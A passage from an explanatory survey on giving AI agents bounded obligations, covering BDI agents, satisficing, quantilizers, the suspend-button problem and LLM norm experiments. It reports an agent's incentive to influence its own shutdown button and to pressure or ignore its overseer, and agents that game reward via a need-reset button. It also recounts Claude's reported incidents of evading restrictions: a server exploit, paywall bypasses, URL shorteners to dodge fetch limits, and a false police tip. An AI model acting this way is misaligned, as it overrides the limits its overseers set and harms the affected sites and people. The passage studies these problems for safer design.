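That is very little, but if the agent's score includes no cost for using the computers, 0.09 is better than nothing.

Counting an action's downsides in the agent's objective helps, but only for the downsides that the designer remembers. For example, an agent that could earn 1 point by working on its own paper would not spend that time on a gain of 0.09. Soares points out that Mickey's formula leaves out most of what Mickey cares about, such as a flooded workshop or somebody's death. Similarly, if the objective counts the agent's time but omits the use of other people's computers, the agent has a reason to save its own time and use their computers.

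A fixed ranking makes the problem worse. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes agents whose utility ranks the probability of avoiding a critically unsafe outcome first and uses everything else only to break ties. If an agent treated a missing review as critically unsafe, it would abandon its own paper to raise the chance of delivering the review from 0.99 to 0.990001. A top-ranked duty that the agent could finish in an afternoon would then occupy it indefinitely.

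BOID and N-2APL use fixed rankings but avoid this problem because they do not compare plans by their chances of success. An N-2APL plan either fits into the schedule or does not. AgentSpeak(RT) agents work to a set confidence level and do not try to exceed it.

Under an ordinary duty, a reviewer seems to owe the chair a review rather than the highest attainable probability of one. Someone who has submitted a review and received a confirmation has done what they promised. The pressure to raise the probability that the review is in from 0.99 to 0.999 comes from maximising an expected score. An ordinary BDI agent holds "the review is in" as a plain belief and drops the goal once it has that belief. A designer who replaces such beliefs with probabilities has to decide how high the probability must be before the agent drops the goal.

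### Can the agent control its own release?

If a duty depends on a condition, a strong optimiser may have a reason to control the condition. Soares gives the broom a suspend button. The broom scores 1 for a full cauldron when the button is off, and 1 for being suspended when it is on. It therefore has a reason to make sure somebody presses the button if suspension is easier than filling the cauldron, and to stop anyone from pressing it if filling is easier.

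The chair's power to release a reviewer creates a similar problem. If release counts as a success in the agent's score, the agent has a reason to badger the chair until the chair releases it. If release counts as a failure, the agent has a reason not to read the chair's messages.

Soares wanted a design that met three requirements. The operator can press a button to switch the agent between its two goals, the agent has no incentive to influence whether anyone presses it, and the agent does have an incentive to avoid breaking it by accident. One proposal adjusts the scores so that the agent expects the same total whether or not somebody presses the button. This removes the incentive to interfere, but the agent then behaves as if nobody would ever press the button, and would accept an update that deleted the button's code. As of 2017, Soares knew of no design that met all three requirements.

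### Settling for enough

Soares says Mickey wanted the broom to "not try too hard". A note to MIRI's transcript of the talk uses the term "mild optimization" for the problem of defining this precisely. One of the oldest ideas for solving it is satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking a good enough result. In the version in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a satisficer chooses the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the reviewing agent would accept the plan with a 0.99 chance of delivery and stop looking.

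The threshold is hard to choose. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that, in one model of satisficing, exploration does not settle when the threshold is too high. If the best available plan has a 0.99 chance of success and the threshold is 0.995, the reviewer keeps searching, much as a maximiser would.

A threshold also fails to exclude extreme plans, because a plan that seizes a thousand computers is good enough too. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves that some tendencies of optimal agents also apply to satisficers. In a small example, three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and two of them require the agent to acquire extra computers first. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. Averaged over the six possible orders, it chooses one of the two that require extra computers two-thirds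 of the time, as does a maximiser.

Quantilizers try to reduce this risk by choosing at random from the best few per cent of actions. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans, and the highest-scoring one is disastrous. A maximiser always picks it. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% picks it one time in 100, and an agent that chooses at random from all the plans picks it one time in 1,000. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) calls satisficing a possible partial solution to the dangers of strong optimisation, and presents quantilizers as a development of the idea.

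An agent may not keep using either method. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that a quantilizer has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds other agents. A satisficing reviewer could likewise build a maximiser and delegate the review to it, since the maximiser would probably get it submitted.

Another approach is to aim for an expected result within a range, with an upper limit as well as a lower one, as the agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) do. A satisficer is the special case in which the range extends to the best achievable result. If the reviewer's range for the chance of delivery were 0.95 to 0.99, a plan that reached 0.999 would overshoot. The upper limit removes the reason for extra effort, but the agent would sometimes avoid being more reliable even when that had no downside.

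Designers can also treat the duty as a threshold that the agent must meet while it optimises something else. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) does this for language models, with one main objective and acceptable levels for the others. The threshold would bound the duty but not the main objective, and the paper leaves open whether satisficing prevents a model from over-optimising its reward.

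### A bounded reward that displaced the task

A limit on what the agent can gain may not keep it on the task. Metoyer (2026) tested this in *Satisfied, Not Solving* with simulated agents that learn by trial and error. In the game DoorKey, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three "needs", for exploring, grasping and opening, which grew over time. They received a reward for reducing these needs, which therefore resembled a state that an agent has to maintain.

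Each need started at 0.5. The total drive was the sum of their squares, and the reward for each step was the fall in this drive:

D = 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.75

An increase in the drive subtracted as much reward as an equal decrease added. The rewards from changes in the drive therefore could not total more than 0.75 per episode, whatever the agent did. Solving the task added a further reward of up to 1. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the game and found that each had a solution with a total reward above 0.75.

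Some agents also had a button that reset all their needs to zero. The best strategy was to press it once or twice and still solve the task. Agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second game, the button reduced the number of successful runs from 20 of 20 to none.

Metoyer attributes this to a failure of learning, since abandoning the task was never the best strategy and the agents' behaviour stayed close to random. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, the agents solved the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they failed in 17 of 20 runs. The experiments used small grid games and one learning algorithm, but they show that capping the reward for a duty does not ensure that an agent carries it out.

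BDI agents have a similar weakness. An agent that could add "the review is in" directly to its beliefs could end its duty without writing the review.

### What the plan library contributes

Most of the BDI agents described so far would not take over a thousand computers, because their plan libraries contain no plan for doing so. The reviewing agent can only write the review or ask a colleague, so it hardly matters whether it maximises or settles for enough. The small plan library may therefore explain much of the restraint that seems to come from the obligation.

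Alechina and colleagues accepted good-enough schedules to save computing time, not to limit the agent's effort. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) similarly explains that agents in general satisfice because information, computing power and time are limited, and that deciding when to stop is part of allocating those resources. An agent that stops only because these resources are scarce would have reason to keep going on a faster computer.

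*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this concern with a theorem. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect substitute for the true reward causes a catastrophe, unless the designers specify the substitute in astronomical detail. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, the same imperfect reward can improve on present results. A plan library imposes this kind of constraint by confining the agent to methods that a programmer has considered.

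A planner that composes its own plans, like the one that Shams and colleagues built, removes this constraint. The other limits then have to hold by themselves:

| Limit | What a more capable planner could do | Should the limit survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A condition for the duty | Bring the condition about, or prevent it | Yes, if the agent cannot influence the condition or gains nothing by doing so |
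| A state that ends the duty | Keep making success slightly more certain, or falsify the evidence | Yes, if a fixed test ends the goal and the agent cannot tamper with it |
| A deadline | Use far more resources before it, or obtain an extension | Yes, but only as a limit on time, and only if the duty lapses |
| Competing motives | Use resources to which nobody gave a value | Partly, and not for a top-ranked duty |
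| Accepting a workable plan | Find an extreme plan that passes, or build a maximiser | Not without further restrictions |

These answers rest on definitions and arguments, because the demonstrations of obligation-based agents used planners too limited to test them. They suggest that a designer with a capable planner should write the stopping point into the goal. For example, the reviewing agent could be given six hours and one computer, and stop for good when the conference's server confirms receipt of the review. If the server then lost the file, the chair would have to give the agent a new duty.

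## Can agents built on language models hold obligations as goals?

A designer can write a stopping point into a goal only if the program contains the goal as a separate item. In an N-2APL agent, the duty to review a paper is such an item, and a programmer can read it, change its priority or delete it.

A language model has no separate item that represents an obligation as a goal. It is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it use tools, such as a web browser, and feeding the results back to it. A norm can reach the model as a sentence in its instructions, such as "Return the review by five o'clock on Friday", or through training, which adjusts the billions of numbers that determine its output.

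*Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with older knowledge-based systems. Adding a fact to a knowledge-based system permanently changes its stored knowledge, and a person can later trace how the system used that fact. A language model uses a fact from its prompt only while the fact remains in its input. Retraining the model is closer to a permanent change, but it is expensive and can alter the rest of the model. The older systems, however, fail when a question falls outside their rules.

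Software around the model can preserve the duty by repeating the sentence about the review in every prompt. But the sentence has no priority number that a programmer could compare with those of other requests, and no built-in rule cancels the duty once the review is submitted.

### Norms without a designed mechanism

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that research on normative multi-agent systems assumes norms emerge through a designed mechanism. By the field's usual definition, a norm has emerged when a set share of a group (35% to 100%, depending on the study) adopts a behaviour through a mechanism specified in advance, such as learning or punishment. This is reasonable when the experimenters built the agents. Anagnou and Salge think the definition cannot be used for language models, because researchers may not know what mechanism is at work in them.

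They propose three tests that rely only on behaviour:

1. **Regularity:** Do the members of the group become more alike in some respect?
2. **Social maintenance:** Does the regularity depend on the members' power to reward or punish one another?
3. **Multiple equilibria:** Could the group have settled on something else under similar conditions?

In one experiment, 24 language-model agents meet in random pairs and each picks one of ten names for an object. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. The group settles on a shared name, which can differ between runs. This result passes all three tests, but the agents tried to match names because the experimenters had told them to collect points.

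Since these tests apply to groups, they cannot show whether a single agent has adopted an obligation. Anagnou and Salge's definition of a stake is more useful for that. An agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened. In N-2APL, the programmer decides how much being blacklisted matters. With a language model, someone has to find out by varying the threat and watching what the agent does. Anagnou and Salge warn that the agent may apologise and promise to improve without acting any differently.

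Language models also acquire what Anagnou and Salge call emulated stakes from training, without anyone intending it. In a simulation by Masumori and Ikegami, the instructions said only that agents would die if their energy fell below zero. When an assigned task required crossing a lethal zone, compliance fell to 33% in GPT-4o and several other models. Anagnou and Salge consider this weaker evidence than that from some other studies, and suggest that the models were following the negative associations of death in their training text. If they are right, a competing motive overrode the task, as one can override an obligation in BOID. But no programmer had ranked the two, and nobody could have checked the ranking beforehand.

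### Recognising a norm

Language models are good at identifying norms in simple situations. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on thirty short stories and thirty comic strips based on them. The stories covered five norms: knocking before entering, not littering, keeping one's place in a queue, being punctual and offering a seat to the elderly. Each norm had six stories, which varied in whether a character followed or broke the norm and whether other people reacted.

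The models answered eight questions about each story. Two were about what the norm was and whom it applied to, and the other six were yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone had broken the norm or scolded the person who did.

| Model | Correct on text | Correct on images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.75% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

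The other two models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and InternVL3. GPT-4o made only three mistakes in its 240 answers about the text. The models had the most trouble with metanorms, which in these stories meant punishing bystanders who failed to punish an offender. Median accuracy was 75% on the metanorm stories, compared with about 96% on ordinary violations.

This test was fairly easy. Each story was about 100 words long and involved one familiar norm, so the models did not have to choose between duties. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores may understate what current models can do.

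More importantly, none of the questions required a model to act. Recognising a duty completes only the first step of the BDI loop. A model that correctly answers that a passenger should have offered a seat may still not offer one when it controls a robot on a bus.

### A list of duties outside the model

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested whether agents act on what they know about their duties. A user gives the agent a project, such as buying equipment, with steps like collecting requirements and choosing a vendor. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and sometimes mentions a step that is already finished. The agent must do each step once, when the user asks for it, unless the step is blocked or cancelled, and repeat it only if explicitly told to. The whole project counts as failed if the agent makes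 a single mistake.

Zhang and colleagues kept a record of the steps outside the model, marking each as to do, blocked, done or cancelled. A step counted as done only when there was a valid receipt, and the agent's own claim to have finished was not enough. They compared four ways of using this information:

- **Transcript:** The agent sees only its instructions and the conversation.
- **Checklist:** It also sees an accurate list of every step's status.
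- **Directive:** Instead of the list, it sees one line about the current request, such as "already done" or "execute now".
- **Enforcement:** It sees the same line, and a gate refuses any action that the record rules out.

The table shows how often the agents completed a ten-step project without a mistake. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem before each reply.

| Method | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning |
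|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Directive | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

In one case, the user mentioned a finished step again without asking the agent to repeat it. The agent noted that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then repeated it. An ordinary BDI agent would have dropped the goal once it believed the step was done, but nothing forced the language model to stop.

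The directive works much like the deontic event that Dignum and colleagues added to the BDI loop, since it presents a particular duty when the agent can act on it. The gate is a filter, so it could not make the agents act. Across ten sets of tests with the larger model, the agents behind the gate omitted 68 required steps. In 35 cases the record wrongly marked the step as blocked, in 16 the agent gave the wrong code or order number, and in 17 it declined to follow the directive.

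More capable models may need less help. DeepSeek V4 Pro, using reasoning, completed all 32 of its projects from the transcript alone when instructed to do each step once. Without that instruction, it completed 16. This suggests that some failures came from unclear instructions rather than the lack of a separate record.

The experiment also leaves out much of how an obligation motivates an agent. The user prompts every step, whereas the reviewing agent has to start on Wednesday without a reminder. Software around a language model could prompt it as a deadline approaches, but Zhang and colleagues did not test duties that expire or conflict. Their record can end a duty but doesn't rank it against anything else the agent might want to do.

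### Language models inside BDI agents

A designer can also start with a BDI agent and let it consult a language model. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) do this in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*. Their agents keep explicit beliefs, goals and plans in AgentSpeak, a BDI programming language. For instance, a coding agent's plan for developing a feature has it prompt a language model to check whether the feature is feasible and then to write the code.

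Dam and colleagues have implemented the core of the individual agents. They represent norms in a fixed format, so that a coding agent can expect a testing agent to check finished code for privacy leaks. They also plan to add reasoning about norms across a team and to run experiments on whether it helps, but they have not yet done either.

The planned reasoner would reject goals and remove plans that violate norms, and watch for violations during execution. These functions alone would not make the testing agent start a test, but the proposal's explicit commitments could. When a coding agent submits its work, the testing agent would commit to supplying results, and the system would generate the message exchange needed. If the testing agent failed, a new commitment could pass the job to someone else.

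Their sample program shows how brittle the explicit part can be. The agent stores its project's address under the name "project_url", but the plan for preparing the project requires "project_repo". An AgentSpeak interpreter treats these as different names, so the plan's condition is never true and the agent cannot start. A person or a language model would probably guess that the two names mean the same thing.

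In *LLM-enabled Social Agents*, Gürcan and Challenger (2026) leave deliberation to the language model. They propose giving each agent a structured description of its role, including its values, responsibilities and limits. Separate stores would hold the agent's norms and commitments, and the system would add the relevant ones to the description each time the model makes a decision. A caregiving agent could then keep track of a promise from last week without relying on the model's memory.

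Gürcan and Challenger have proposed this system but have not built it. Its success would depend heavily on how it selects what to insert. If it left out the promise, the model would decide as though the promise didn't exist, even though it was still in the store.

### Working around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases in which an agent went too far. In October, the company reported four kinds of behaviour by its language model Claude:

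- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL shortening services to avoid limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

In most of the incidents, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Anthropic withheld some details to protect the organisations involved, so any account of which limits were missing is partly guesswork.

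Suppose Claude's task was to collect the data behind the fee. A rule that ended the task on success would not have helped, because Claude did not have the data yet. A deadline would have limited the time Claude spent without restricting the methods it tried. Settling for a good enough plan would not have helped either, since a workaround that delivers the data is good enough by that standard.

The most plausible interpretation is that Claude had no prohibition that outranked the task and no rule for when to give up. A BDI agent whose only plan required a token would have found no applicable plan and dropped the goal as unachievable. Claude can devise new methods, so it kept going when it couldn't use the normal one. Its designers would have to specify that some obstacles are reasons to stop, even when there is a way around them.

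It is also possible that Claude took the restriction for a technical fault rather than a norm, in which case giving prohibitions a higher priority would have made no difference. The cases with URL shorteners suggest another difficulty. The fetching tool's limits were already a kind of gate, but if they depended on the address as written, a short link could disguise a page that the tool would otherwise have blocked.

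The form submissions may have had a different cause. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, leaving the name and contact fields blank. The agent apparently had no barrier to overcome. It needed a rule against making false statements to the police, or it needed to realise that the form was real.

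Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. Like a small plan library, this limits the actions available to the agent without changing how it weighs a task against a restriction.

### Norms that nobody has formalised

An explicit store works best when someone can state exactly what a duty requires and when it ends. Zhang and colleagues tried their gate on a customer-service test based on an airline's written policy. With the gate, the larger model's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of conversations in which it made a wrongful change fell from 54% to 35%. The smaller model rarely attempted such changes, so the gate had no effect on it.

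The results were worse when the duty depended on interpreting ordinary language. In a test of whether agents notice the right moment to carry out an earlier intention, the larger model scored 77% when shown a record of its intentions and 70–72% with the gates. With the smaller model, the strictest gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were actions the agent should have taken. The smaller model's score fell to 55%, below the 63% it achieved with the transcript alone.

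Rewording the user's requests caused similar problems in the project test. The software still matched nearly 98% of requests to the right step, but the success rate fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with enforcement. When the software picked the wrong step, it could report an unfinished job to the agent as done. Agents that worked from the transcript or the checklist did about as well as before.

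Language models have an advantage with norms that nobody has written in a formal language. N-Jason's robot could respond to a fire alarm only because the institution sent it an obligation in the right format. A language model could read a handwritten sign saying "Fire, use the back stairs", and might also work out that a stranger lying in the street needs help.

A hybrid agent could use this ability to fill its store. In the project test, the models converted the user's instructions into the record behind the gates. They extracted prerequisites and cancellations with at least 99.5% accuracy, but were less reliable when the user changed the plan. The smaller model correctly recorded only 68% of cases where the user dropped a prerequisite.

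A language model could read the chair's email for the reviewing agent and create an entry with the paper, the deadline and the sanction. The chair could check the entry before the agent relied on it. The duty could end when the conference's server sent a receipt. The agent would still need a way to rank the review against its other goals, including dealing with a family emergency that nobody had entered in the store.
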